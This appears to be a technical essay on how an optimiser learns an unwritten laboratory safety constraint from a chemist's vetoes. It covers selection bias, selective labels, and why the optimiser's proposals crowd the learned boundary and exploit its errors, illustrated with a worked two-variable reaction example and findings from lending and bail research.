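# Learning Constraints from Vetoes of an Optimiser's Own Proposals: Selection Bias and Crowding at the Boundary

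## How an optimiser learns a constraint from vetoes

An optimiser searches a space of candidates, such as chemical experiments, engineering designs or courses of action, for those that score highest on a stated objective. Often a person reviews each candidate before anyone acts on it and refuses, or vetoes, some for reasons the objective leaves out, such as that the mixture might explode, the furnace cannot hold that temperature, or the result would interest nobody. Vetoes usually come without reasons, but a learning algorithm can still use the record of approvals and vetoes to fit a model of what the person accepts. The optimiser can then limit its search to candidates that the model predicts the person will accept.

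Learning from vetoes has two weaknesses, and both arise because the optimiser chooses which candidates the person judges. The record covers only the regions where the optimiser searched, so the model can be wrong elsewhere without anyone noticing. The objective also pushes later proposals towards the edge of what the model accepts, where a small error can make the model misjudge a proposal.

### The loop

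Write f(x) for the score of a candidate x. One round of the loop goes like this:

1. The optimiser searches for the x with the highest f(x) among the candidates that the current model of the person's approval accepts. In the first round there is no record yet, so the search is limited only by whatever rules the laboratory wrote down in advance.
2. The optimiser submits that candidate, the proposal, to a person.
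3. The person answers yes or no. After a yes the laboratory runs the experiment; after a no it does not.
4. The proposal and the answer go into the record.
5. The learning algorithm refits the model to the whole record, and the next search begins.

The true constraint is the rule that separates acceptable candidates from unacceptable ones, whether or not anyone has written it down. A candidate that satisfies it is feasible. The learned constraint is the model that step 5 produces. Each constraint has a boundary, the surface between the candidates that satisfy it and those that don't, and the two boundaries may differ.

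*C-GLISp* (Zhu, Piga and Bemporad, 2021) describes a close match from control engineering, a method for tuning a controller such as the program that steers an autonomous car. The method proposes a set of parameters, and a human calibrator watches the resulting test, labels it as feasible or not and as satisfactory or not, and compares it with an earlier test. In the method's predecessor, the only sign that a candidate was unacceptable was that it lost such comparisons. The explicit labels make it possible to fit a separate model of acceptability. Its estimate at an untried point is a weighted average of all past labels, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0, with weights that fall steeply with distance. The estimate therefore lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability, and the search for the next candidate penalises points where it is low. The important difference from the veto loop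 is that the calibrator judges a test after it has run, whereas a veto prevents the test.

### Bayesian optimisation

Most of the relevant research uses Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for problems where each trial is expensive and nobody has a formula for the outcome. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical materials problem as having 5 to 15 adjustable variables, where each experiment takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. The method fits a surrogate model to the trials so far. For each untried candidate, the surrogate gives a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is small near past trials and large far from them. An acquisition function ranks the candidates using both numbers, and the top candidate becomes the next experiment. One common acquisition function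 adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted score. Suppose candidate A has a predicted score of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and candidate B has 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.2. If the multiple is 2, A ranks at 0.9 and B at 1.1, so the laboratory tries B, which has a lower predicted score but is less explored. The laboratory then adds the result to the data and can refit the surrogate.

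In one version of this cycle, described in the tutorial by Yu and colleagues, an expert may reject the algorithm's suggestion and substitute something else, or pick from several candidates. But the dataset in their pseudocode includes only the experiments that the laboratory runs, so nothing prevents the algorithm from suggesting a near copy of a rejected candidate in the next round. The veto loop adds a second model alongside the one for the score and trains it on both refusals and approvals.

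### Why the rule stays unwritten

A laboratory should write down the rules it can, and vetoes can help it learn the rest. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, advise imposing known safety limits, instrument ranges and impossible recipes as hard constraints, and learning only the boundaries that remain uncertain.

Some of the remaining knowledge is hard to write as a formula. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, give the example of a chemical synthesis in which certain combinations of reagents explode. The chemist may know which ones, but the shape of the forbidden region can be too complicated to express as a separate limit on each variable, and finding its boundary by experiment would be dangerous. They suggest using an oracle, a function that marks any candidate as valid or invalid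 without running it and never errs. A chemist who vetoes proposals serves the same purpose, but is slower and can make mistakes.

Other vetoes concern whether an experiment is worth doing, which a yield or strength measurement does not show. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says human scientists are still better than machines at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, observe that the equipment in automated laboratories runs the experiments, but a person still decides whether a proposed set of them is feasible, useful and informative. They regard this as a bottleneck and want an AI agent to take over the decision.

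People also use tacit knowledge, which they cannot spell out. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports interviews with 12 laboratory and field scientists about AI tools. One, who tests a robot in deserts and on volcanoes, could not put into words how it moves, and so could not get useful help from a chatbot when the robot broke down. Another, who makes measurements for nuclear fusion experiments, said that data quality often has no clear right or wrong, and that the working question is "is this within the realm of acceptability?" That is very close to the question a person answers when deciding whether to veto a proposal. The interviewees were mostly early in their careers and nobody asked them to supervise an optimiser, so the interviews show that scientists make such judgements in laboratories, but not how well a model could learn them.

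### Who chooses the experiments now

In self-driving laboratories, software already selects, runs and analyses physical experiments in a closed cycle. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot mix dyes to match a target colour spectrum. It completed six campaigns of 48 experiments each with no human intervention. Bayesian optimisation chose the mixtures in three campaigns and matched two of the three targets. An agent built on the language model Claude Opus 5 chose them in the other three and matched all three targets. Nobody needed to veto a mixture, because the ingredients were food colouring and water, and the main restriction, that the volumes add up to 250 microlitres, was simple enough to write into the search from the start.

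People are more closely involved when the experiments use real chemistry. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent choose the order of measurements on a chemical analyser after chemists had reviewed the experimental design and a researcher had approved a set of limits. About 20 minutes into the campaign, the researcher asked for a measurement of every sample and raised the cap from 20 injections to 30. Because the researcher approves a whole region of actions in advance instead of each measurement, this system produces far fewer labels than asking a person to accept or veto every proposal would. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a more direct intervention. In a search for catalysts that convert carbon dioxide, scientists edited the curves of the system's learned classifier by hand to reflect what they knew of the chemistry. Such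 edits convey much more than a yes or no, but they require a model simple enough to read and an expert who can state the correction.

### What a single veto records

Vetoes and failed experiments both mark a candidate as bad, and much of the research on unknown constraints is about failed experiments. A failure is a physical result, so if a recipe yields no usable material, the laboratory has used a run and learned something about the recipe. Wakabayashi and Otsuka distinguish this from a missing measurement. When an instrument breaks down, the sample may have been good, and the right response may be to measure it again. A veto uses no run, but it records a person's judgement about an experiment that nobody performed, so the laboratory never finds out what would have happened. Methods for failed experiments, such as those compared in the Anubis benchmark, therefore apply only partly to vetoes.

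A veto is also a binary label, which carries less information than a measured distance to the limit. Suppose an optimiser doesn't know a vessel's pressure limit. If a gauge shows 2 bar to spare at 100 degrees and 1 bar to spare at 110, a straight line through the two readings predicts that the vessel will reach its limit near 120 degrees, before any run has come close to it. Two approvals at the same temperatures show only that the vessel reaches its limit somewhere above 110. In *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, Le Digabel and Wild (2015) suggest interpolation for constraints with a measurable degree of violation and classification for yes-or-no constraints.

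Gelbart and colleagues show that one statistical framework can handle both numerical readings and yes-or-no answers. They assume a hidden function that is zero or positive exactly where the constraint holds. When the constraint is a limit on a program's running time, each trial gives a noisy reading of that function, and the updated model has an exact formula. In their other example, at least 95 per cent of tasters must like a low-calorie cookie. Each taster gives only a yes or no, so the hidden function sets the probability of a yes, and the update must be approximated by sampling. Vetoes usually provide less information than the cookie tastings, because one chemist gives one answer per proposal.

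The veto is also unusual under Le Digabel and Wild's taxonomy, which separates constraints that can be checked before running a simulation from those that need a run, and constraints in the problem statement from hidden ones that the solver does not know about. A hidden constraint always needs a run to reveal it. A chemist's unstated rule is hidden from the optimiser, but the chemist can check it in advance, so it fits none of the nine classes unless the chemist's inspection counts as the run. Counting it that way is reasonable, since the chemist's attention is the scarce resource, but methods for hidden constraints assume evidence from an actual outcome, which the veto loop lacks.

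### Two gaps

Two separate gaps can open between the learned constraint and what the laboratory wants.

One gap is between the learned constraint and the chemist's vetoes. The model accepts a candidate that the chemist would refuse, or refuses one that the chemist would accept. More labels in the right places narrow this gap.

The other gap is between the vetoes and what the person cares about. A chemist who wants to prevent fires may approve a dangerous mixture at the end of a long day, or refuse a harmless one because it resembles something that went wrong years ago. More labels of the same sort don't narrow this gap, because a model that reproduced every verdict would reproduce the mistakes too. Zhu and colleagues let their model of the calibrator's preferences violate some of the stated comparisons, partly because a calibrator's assessments can contradict each other, and Gelbart and colleagues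 note that the same taster may judge the same cookie differently on different days. Allowing for noise helps when the errors go in both directions, but it doesn't correct for a chemist who is consistently too lenient with one class of mixture.

Goodhart's law is that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the law to AI systems in general, arguing that the objective a system learns is at best a proxy for the true goal, and that strong optimisation can break the correlation between them. In the veto loop, the learned constraint is a proxy for the chemist's verdict, which is itself a proxy for safety or scientific worth.

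### A running example

A laboratory runs a reaction with two settings, temperature u and concentration v, each scaled from 0 (the lowest value considered) to 1 (the highest). The optimiser maximises u + 0.5v, so an increase in temperature counts twice as much as an equal increase in concentration. For simplicity, the optimiser starts with this formula and has to learn only the constraint.

A chemist reads every proposal and vetoes any run with u + v above 1, because a mixture that is both hot and concentrated could run out of control. The chemist never states this rule but applies it without error, and it captures exactly what the chemist cares about. In this example, the vetoes therefore match the true constraint, and only the learned constraint can differ from them.

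The first four proposals keep the concentration at 0.4 and raise the temperature in steps:

| u | v | Score, u + 0.5v | u + v | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | approved |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | approved |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | vetoed |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | vetoed |

The learner is given the two settings and the verdict for each run, with no hint that the sum in the fourth column matters. A limit on temperature alone, anywhere between 0.6 and 0.7, reproduces all four verdicts, and a learner that picks the midpoint sets it at 0.65. The distance-weighted average that Zhu and colleagues use gives the same limit. At u = 0.65, whatever the value of v, the approved run at 0.6 is as far away as the vetoed run at 0.7, and the approved run at 0.5 is as far away as the vetoed run at 0.8, so the estimated probability of approval is one half. At any lower temperature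 the approved runs are nearer and the estimate rises above one half, so the learned constraint is "u at most 0.65".

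## What a record of vetoes cannot show

The rule "u at most 0.65" agrees with the chemist on all four recorded proposals, yet it is wrong about more than a quarter of the mixtures that the laboratory could run. Since u and v both go from 0 to 1, every possible mixture is a point in a square of area 1, and areas measure how often the rule is wrong. The learned boundary is the vertical line u = 0.65 and the true boundary is the diagonal u + v = 1. Together they cut the square into four regions:

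| | Chemist would approve | Chemist would veto |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accepts | 0.43875 | 0.21125 |
| Rule refuses | 0.06125 | 0.28875 |

A false acceptance is a candidate that the learned constraint accepts and the true constraint forbids. At any temperature u up to 0.65, the chemist would veto concentrations above 1 − u, a range of length u, so false acceptances cover an area of 0.65²/2 = 0.21125. A false rejection is a candidate that the learned constraint rejects and the true constraint allows. Above 0.65, the chemist would approve concentrations up to 1 − u, so false rejections cover an area of 0.35²/2 = 0.06125. The learned constraint is therefore wrong on 27.25 per cent of the square, and 32.5 per cent of what it accepts (0.21125 out of 0.65) is forbidden.

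All four proposals had a concentration of 0.4, so the record contains no evidence about what concentration does.

### Error on the proposals and error everywhere

Write c(x) for the chemist's verdict on candidate x, 1 for a yes and 0 for a veto, and h(x) for the verdict that the learned constraint predicts. Let q be the proposal distribution, meaning how often the optimiser proposes candidates from each part of the space. Let p be the distribution of candidates on which the laboratory wants the model to be right. In the example, p treats every point of the square alike. The model then has two error rates, or risks:

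R_q(h) = E[1{h(x) ≠ c(x)}], with x drawn from q

R_p(h) = E[1{h(x) ≠ c(x)}], with x drawn from p

The expression in braces counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A learning algorithm that fits the record is minimising an estimate of R_q, because every labelled candidate came from q. The laboratory cares about R_p. For a finite list of candidates, the gap between them is

R_p(h) − R_q(h) = Σ (p(x) − q(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ c(x)}

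The gap is large when the model misjudges candidates that are much rarer among the optimiser's proposals than under p. This is selection bias, the error that arises because the labelled candidates are not a representative sample of those the model will judge.

Suppose the optimiser went on proposing mixtures at v = 0.4, spread evenly over all temperatures. On that line the true limit is u = 0.6, so "u at most 0.65" is wrong only between 0.6 and 0.65. This makes R_q 5 per cent, while R_p is 27.25 per cent. With enough labels on the line, the learner would find the limit of 0.6 exactly and R_q would fall to zero, but R_p would fall only to 26 per cent (0.18 of false acceptance plus 0.08 of false rejection), however many more labels came from the same line.

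*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives the general version. As the sample grows, the error measured on labelled cases converges to the error rate among the kind of cases that get labelled, which may differ from the rate in the whole population. The paper's cases are independent draws, but in the veto loop each proposal depends on the earlier verdicts, so q shifts from round to round and is best read as a mixture over all the rounds so far.

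### Which errors the loop corrects

The optimiser's objective determines which of the rule's errors are found. Under "u at most 0.65", the highest-scoring candidate is u = 0.65 and v = 1, with a score of 1.15. It is a false acceptance, since u + v is 1.65. The optimiser proposes it in the next round, the chemist vetoes it, and the learner gets its first evidence about concentration.

What happens next depends on the learner. Suppose it adds an upper limit on concentration and lowers one of the two limits after each veto, without excluding any mixture that the chemist has approved. The top-scoring candidate is always at both limits. Because the limits must admit the approved mixture at u = 0.6 and v = 0.4, the sum at that corner exceeds 1 until the limits reach exactly those values. The chemist therefore vetoes one proposal after another until the search closes in on that mixture, which was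 already approved in the second round and scores 0.8. The best mixture that the chemist would allow is u = 1 and v = 0, with a score of 1.0. The temperature limit falsely rejected this mixture from the start and only goes down, so the optimiser never proposes it.

So a high-scoring false acceptance is soon corrected, because the optimiser proposes the candidate and receives a veto, while a false rejection persists because it removes the candidate from the search. A low-scoring false acceptance also goes unnoticed. The mixture u = 0.1 and v = 0.95 is forbidden but scores only 0.575, so the optimiser won't propose it while a known mixture scores 0.8. A refit after another veto might exclude it. Otherwise, the error stays in the model until the objective changes. If the laboratory later fixed the temperature at 0.1 to save energy and asked for the highest possible concentration, forbidden mixtures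 of this kind would rank highest.

Psychologists and organisation theorists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that it can arise even when the learner keeps sampling an option after bad results. In one example, a learner samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The true average is zero and the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average is −0.141 in expectation and falls below zero 58.7 per cent of the time, because ten further samples dilute a lucky start more than one further sample dilutes an unlucky one. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for adaptive clinical trials, where treatments that look promising early get more patients, so the observed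 averages understate every treatment's effect.

These results concern repeated noisy measurements of the same option, whereas an optimiser rarely proposes the same mixture twice. They apply most directly when the chemist makes mistakes. If the chemist wrongly approves a mixture, the optimiser tends to propose similar ones, which gives the chemist more chances to object. If the chemist wrongly vetoes a mixture, the optimiser moves away, and the mistake stays in the record without verdicts on similar mixtures that could reveal it.

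People fall into the same trap as the learner in the running example. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) describes an earlier experiment by Rich and Gureckis in which participants decided whether to approach cartoon bees. A friendly bee gave one point and a dangerous bee cost three. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features, such as six legs and a striped body. When participants learned a bee's type only by approaching it, fewer than 25 per cent found the two-feature rule. Most of the others relied on one of the features and avoided every bee that had it, so they never learned that many of those bees were friendly. When participants saw the answer whether or not they approached, most found the two-feature rule. The size of the effect varies. In a later study of 75 people, *Examining the Relationship Between Selective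 Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2024), about 21 per cent ended on a one-feature rule and 48 per cent on the correct one.

Li and colleagues also reversed the payoffs, so that the combination of features marked the friendly bees and most bees were dangerous. Participants were then much more likely to learn the full rule. Li and colleagues attribute this to the extra attention people give to losses. The asymmetry in feedback would predict the same result without any change in attention. With the original payoffs, the one-feature rule makes people avoid friendly bees, so they get no feedback. When the payoffs are reversed, the same rule makes them approach dangerous bees, and they discover their mistake immediately.

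### Selective labels

Statisticians have studied the same problem in lending and bail, where a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant commits another offence before trial only if the judge grants release. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, calls such data selective labels. In medicine, the problem has an older name, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983 on patients whose disease status was known only if doctors had ordered a definitive test.

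*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) states that a model trained on such data estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where X is the recorded features of a case, Y is the outcome, and D = 1 is the decision that makes the outcome visible. In court, this is the chance of reoffending among defendants with features X whom a judge chose to release. The court wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a defendant with features X would reoffend if released. If judges release the calmer of two defendants with identical files, the first probability is lower than the second.

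The standard corrections for a skewed sample rest on two assumptions. The first is that the decision depends only on recorded features, so that among cases with the same X, labelled cases resemble unlabelled ones. The second, positivity, is that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label, or P(D = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x that can occur. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that positivity rarely holds under selective labels, because the cases that experts find easiest to refuse never get an outcome. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. A model's predictions about such defendants are extrapolated from other people, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees they are correct.

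The veto loop filters candidates twice instead of once. The optimiser decides which candidates reach the chemist, and the chemist decides which of those the laboratory runs. A candidate the optimiser never proposes has neither a verdict nor an experimental result, a vetoed one has only a verdict, and an approved one has both. The learned constraint is trained on verdicts, so unlike a bank, the learner sees the refusals, and only the optimiser's filter biases it. If the laboratory also trains a model on experimental results, such as one that predicts which runs overheat, both filters bias that model, and the chemist's filter works just as the bank's does.

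The assumption about recorded features usually holds for the verdicts, because the optimiser chose each proposal using only the recorded settings and earlier verdicts. It may fail for the experimental results, since a chemist may refuse a run because a reagent looks old, which the data don't record. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from lending, where staff may turn down an applicant because of a court judgment that the scoring model doesn't include.

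Positivity fails much more severely in the veto loop than in a court. A defendant whom one judge would detain might have come before a more lenient one. An optimiser that always proposes the top-scoring candidate gives that candidate a probability of 1 of being proposed and every other candidate a probability of 0. Software that screens computations before running them has the same problem. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which a predictor that uses little compute scores possible computations, a model that uses much more compute runs only those above a threshold, and the results retrain the predictor. The selection formula gives everything below the threshold a probability of exactly zero of being run, so the loop never corrects a score that is wrongly below it.

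In a continuous space, any single point has zero probability, so the corresponding condition is absolute continuity, which means that any region the later candidates can reach with positive probability must also have had positive probability when the labels were collected. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) notes this requirement for an existing method that reweights old data to restore a statistical guarantee. Four proposals on the line v = 0.4 don't meet the requirement, because the line has no area and the next proposal, at v = 1, is far from that line.

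Counting a missing label as a veto would teach the model the wrong boundary. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the same warning about counting a missing measurement as a failed experiment.

Theorists call the basic difficulty apple tasting, where a learner finds out whether an item is good only if it predicts that the item is good. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) analyses a version in which the learner also picks the order of the items, which brings it close to the veto loop. The learner's history contains the item's true label after a positive prediction and a blank after a negative one. A class of rules counts as learnable if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of items, and every good item the learner turns down counts as a mistake. An optimiser, however, sees no penalty for a good mixture that it never proposes, so its own record gives it no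 reason to look again.

It can even be rational not to look for false rejections. Wei studies a lender who faces applicants with no distinguishing features and an unknown repayment rate. If the lender values early profits more than late ones, the best policy is to accept applicants until the evidence looks bad enough and then stop for good, which also ends the learning. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy is to keep accepting applicants with some positive probability, whatever the evidence so far. A laboratory with twenty runs left is closer to the lender who values early profits, and it may do better to leave a few false rejections uncorrected than to use runs looking for them.

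### Retraining on accepted cases alone

Regular retraining doesn't necessarily correct for a selective record. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that one round of retraining on accepted cases can leave a model as far from the right one as the range of its parameter allows. They prove this (Proposition 3.1) with a small lending example.

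Each applicant has one feature x, equal to −1 for ninety per cent of applicants and 1 for the other ten per cent. Every applicant would repay. The model has one parameter θ, between 0 and some maximum B. It gives each applicant a score of θx, accepts those with a score of at least 0, and predicts repayment with probability σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimises the usual log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

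With a label for every applicant, the average penalty is

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this expression is σ(θ) − 0.1. When θ ≥ 0, σ(θ) is at least 0.5, so the slope is positive and the penalty is lowest at θ = 0. At that value every applicant scores 0, so the lender accepts everyone, which is the right decision.

Now suppose the lender starts with any θ above 0, however small. The lender refuses applicants with x = −1, whose scores are negative, so only those with x = 1 get a label, and they all repay. The penalty on the labelled cases is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps falling as θ rises, so retraining moves θ all the way to B, although the right answer was 0. Using the new model, the lender refuses the same ninety per cent as before, with more confidence, and further rounds change nothing.

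With B = 5, the retrained model predicts a 99.3 per cent chance of repayment for the applicants it accepts and 0.7 per cent for those it refuses, all of whom would have repaid. Its average penalty is about 0.007 on the accepted applicants and about 4.5 on the whole population. At θ = 0, the penalty would have been 0.69 on both.

The example is extreme, built to show how large the gap can be. Part of the problem is that the model has no constant term, so it cannot represent that everybody repays. If it learns to classify x = 1 as good, it must classify x = −1 as bad. A chemist's rule may fit its model better. But the mechanism requires no noise or change in the applicants' behaviour, and it also applies to a laboratory that retrains only on approved runs. Valdrighi and colleagues address the problem with a retraining method that assumes the worst about the missing labels, within stated limits.

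*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that a model of the right form can fail too. In its theorem, one case in ten belongs to a group that shares no features with the others, so the model can learn about the group only from the group's own labels. The labels are noisy, and the group's true value lies just above the cutoff for acceptance. There is a fixed chance that the first few labels put the estimate below the cutoff. The model then rejects the whole group and gets no more labels from it, so the estimate is never corrected and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The same could happen in a laboratory when one of the settings is a choice of solvent, because verdicts on one solvent may carry no information about another. If the chemist's first verdict on a solvent was a mistaken veto, the optimiser may never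 propose that solvent again.

### Why held-out accuracy looks good

The usual check on a trained model is to hold out some of the labelled data, train on the rest, and count the errors on the held-out part. This detects a model that has memorised its training data, but it cannot detect selection bias, because the held-out cases passed through the same filter as the training cases and so the check estimates R_q. In the running example, a learner with plenty of labels at v = 0.4 would score 100 per cent on held-out proposals but 74 per cent on the whole square.

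Kozodoi and colleagues measured the gap in a simulated lending business that repeatedly trained a scoring model on the applicants it had accepted. When they tested the model on accepted applicants, about 1.4 per cent of the loans it would approve appeared likely to go bad. On a representative sample of all applicants, the figure was about 21 per cent. The figures differed because the accepted applicants did not represent the population. For example, the most common values of one feature lay in a range where the lender had accepted nobody, so neither the training data nor the test data drawn from accepted applicants contained any cases from that range.

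The gap was smaller on real data. Kozodoi and colleagues had records from an online lender that had approved some loans at random, which gave them a true sample of borrowers. Estimates of the bad-loan rate from accepted applicants were typically off by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 20 points in the simulation. In the veto loop, the gap is probably closer to the simulation's, or even larger, because the lender accepted 20 to 40 per cent of applicants, whereas an optimiser proposes a tiny fraction of the candidates in its space and picks them for being extreme.

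De-Arteaga and colleagues found a similar problem in records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. In one test, the researchers altered the data so that every report workers were not very likely to investigate counted as harmless. A model trained only on the investigated reports did poorly on the rest, but its poor performance was visible only when the test set included uninvestigated reports.

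The same problem affects regulation. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) observes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and that a figure based only on observed outcomes may overstate accuracy. A laboratory that reports 98 per cent agreement between its learned constraint and its chemist should therefore report where the tested candidates came from. If they were all the optimiser's own proposals, the figure supports no conclusion about the rest of the space.

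### When the bias does no harm

A skewed record is enough if the learner already knows the form of the rule. Suppose the learner in the running example knew that the chemist limits the sum u + v and had to find only the limit. The same four proposals show that the limit lies between 1.0 and 1.1. If the learner takes the midpoint, 1.05, its rule is wrong on 4.9 per cent of the square instead of 27.25 per cent. The errors are all false acceptances, in the strip between the lines u + v = 1.0 and u + v = 1.05. The next proposal would be u = 1 and v = 0.05, which the chemist would veto. Further vetoes would bring the learner's limit down towards 1.0 and its proposals towards the true best mixture.

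The family of rules must contain the true one and be narrow enough for the labels at hand to single out one rule, or nearly so. The family of all straight boundaries contains the true boundary, u + v = 1, but it also contains u = 0.65, and both fit the four verdicts perfectly. Kozodoi and colleagues report advice from earlier work on credit that models such as logistic regression need no correction when acceptance depends only on recorded features. Similarly, this advice assumes that the model has the right form and that the accepted cases vary enough to determine its parameters. The lender in Proposition 3.1 uses a form of logistic regression and accepts on a recorded feature alone, yet its model ends up at the wrong extreme.

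The bias is also harmless if the proposals already cover the space. If the optimiser proposes every part of the space at least 1/k times as often as p would, then R_p is at most k times R_q. With k = 10, an error rate of 1 per cent on the proposals guarantees at most 10 per cent overall. An optimiser may come near such coverage in its early rounds, when its predictions are uncertain everywhere and it tries widely spaced candidates, and a laboratory can add coverage by having the chemist judge some candidates picked at random. In the lending simulation, the loss from bias shrank as the lender accepted a larger share of applicants. But as an optimiser homes in on the best candidates, its coverage gets worse. The older verdicts still cover the space, while the new ones are concentrated in one small region and make up a growing share of the record.

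Sometimes the model extrapolates correctly by luck or because the world is simple. In the unaltered hotline records, the model that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained on investigated reports largely agreed with the workers, also giving low risk scores to reports they would confidently have dismissed. The researchers could check this because their records included the reports that nobody investigated and the workers' decision on each one. An optimiser's log has no entries for candidates it never proposed, so a laboratory has to ask the chemist about some of them before it can tell whether its model extrapolates well.

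## Why proposals gather at the edge and exploit its errors

Under the rule "u at most 0.65", the optimiser in the running example proposes a mixture exactly on the limit. Constrained searches usually end this way. If the score is still rising at the boundary of the region that the learned constraint accepts, the highest-scoring accepted candidate lies on that boundary. Proposals therefore gather there, a pattern called boundary-hugging. At the boundary, even a small error in the learned constraint can let a forbidden candidate through.

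### Why the best accepted candidate lies on the boundary

Suppose a candidate x lies inside the accepted region, some distance from its boundary and from the limits of the search space. The learned constraint then also accepts every candidate close enough to x. Write ∇f(x) for the slope of the score at x, a vector that points in the direction of steepest increase. A small step in that direction, scaled by ε, gives a score of about

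f(x + ε∇f(x)) ≈ f(x) + ε‖∇f(x)‖²

If the slope at x is not zero, this is higher than f(x), so x cannot be the best accepted candidate. The argument fails only if the score peaks inside the accepted region. For example, when a robot mixes dyes to match a target colour, the best mixture is the one that matches, and the constraint may not affect which mixture is best.

In the running example the slope is (1, 0.5) everywhere, so the returned proposal (the candidate the optimiser settles on) is the forbidden corner at u = 0.65 and v = 1, which scores 1.15. The best allowed mixture, u = 1 and v = 0, scores 1.0 and also lies on a boundary, the true one.

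No allowed mixture scores above 1.0, so every mixture that does is forbidden. More generally, if the learned constraint accepts even one candidate that outscores the best allowed one, a thorough optimiser will return a forbidden candidate. These errors can fill a tiny region. In the example, false acceptances cover 21 per cent of the square, but those that score above 1.0 fill only the triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (0.65, 1) and (0.65, 0.7), or 2.25 per cent of the square. A mixture picked at random has about a 1 in 44 chance of landing in the triangle, but the optimiser returns its highest-scoring corner.

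### How the search selects errors in its own favour

An example is a reaction whose only setting is temperature and whose score rises with temperature. The true limit is T and the learned limit is T + e, where the error e is equally likely to be positive or negative. The optimiser proposes T + e, which is forbidden whenever e is positive, so the proposal violates the constraint half the time. Smaller errors reduce the size of the overshoot but not its frequency. This result is expected when a learner draws its boundary where the estimated probability of approval is one half, because even if its probabilities are accurate, the chemist will veto about half the proposals on the boundary.

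Having several directions to choose from makes matters worse. Suppose the laboratory can use any of K solvents, each with its own temperature limit. The true limits are all the same, the solvents score equally well at the same temperature, and the errors in the learned limits are independent. The optimiser picks the solvent with the highest learned limit, because that solvent allows the highest score. Its proposal is allowed only if none of the K errors is positive, which has probability 2^(−K). The chance of a violation is therefore

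1 − 2^(−K)

If the errors also follow a normal distribution, the average overshoot grows with K as well:

| Number of solvents, K | Chance of a violation | Average overshoot, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.54 |

With five solvents and errors of 5 degrees, the optimiser proposes a temperature almost 6 degrees too high on average because it picks the highest of the five learned limits, even though each limit is unbiased. If the chemist vetoes the proposal and the learner then corrects that solvent's limit, the optimiser proposes the solvent with the next highest limit. This process corrects every limit that is too high, which takes 2.5 vetoes on average, but leaves the limits that are too low unchanged.

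The formula assumes that the solvents are equally attractive and the errors are independent. If one solvent is far better than the rest, the optimiser picks it whatever the errors are, and the chance of a violation falls to one half. The same happens if the errors have a common cause, such as a chemist who is too lenient about everything, because the K limits then rise and fall together. Real problems lie between these extremes, and a laboratory can't count its K, so the formula explains why the violation rate can be much higher than one half but doesn't predict the rate.

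### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average. This is the same calculation as the row for three solvents above.

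The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate. The original paper overstated how quickly this happens. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart. The corrected figure falls to 0.21 at two standard deviations and 0.07 at three.

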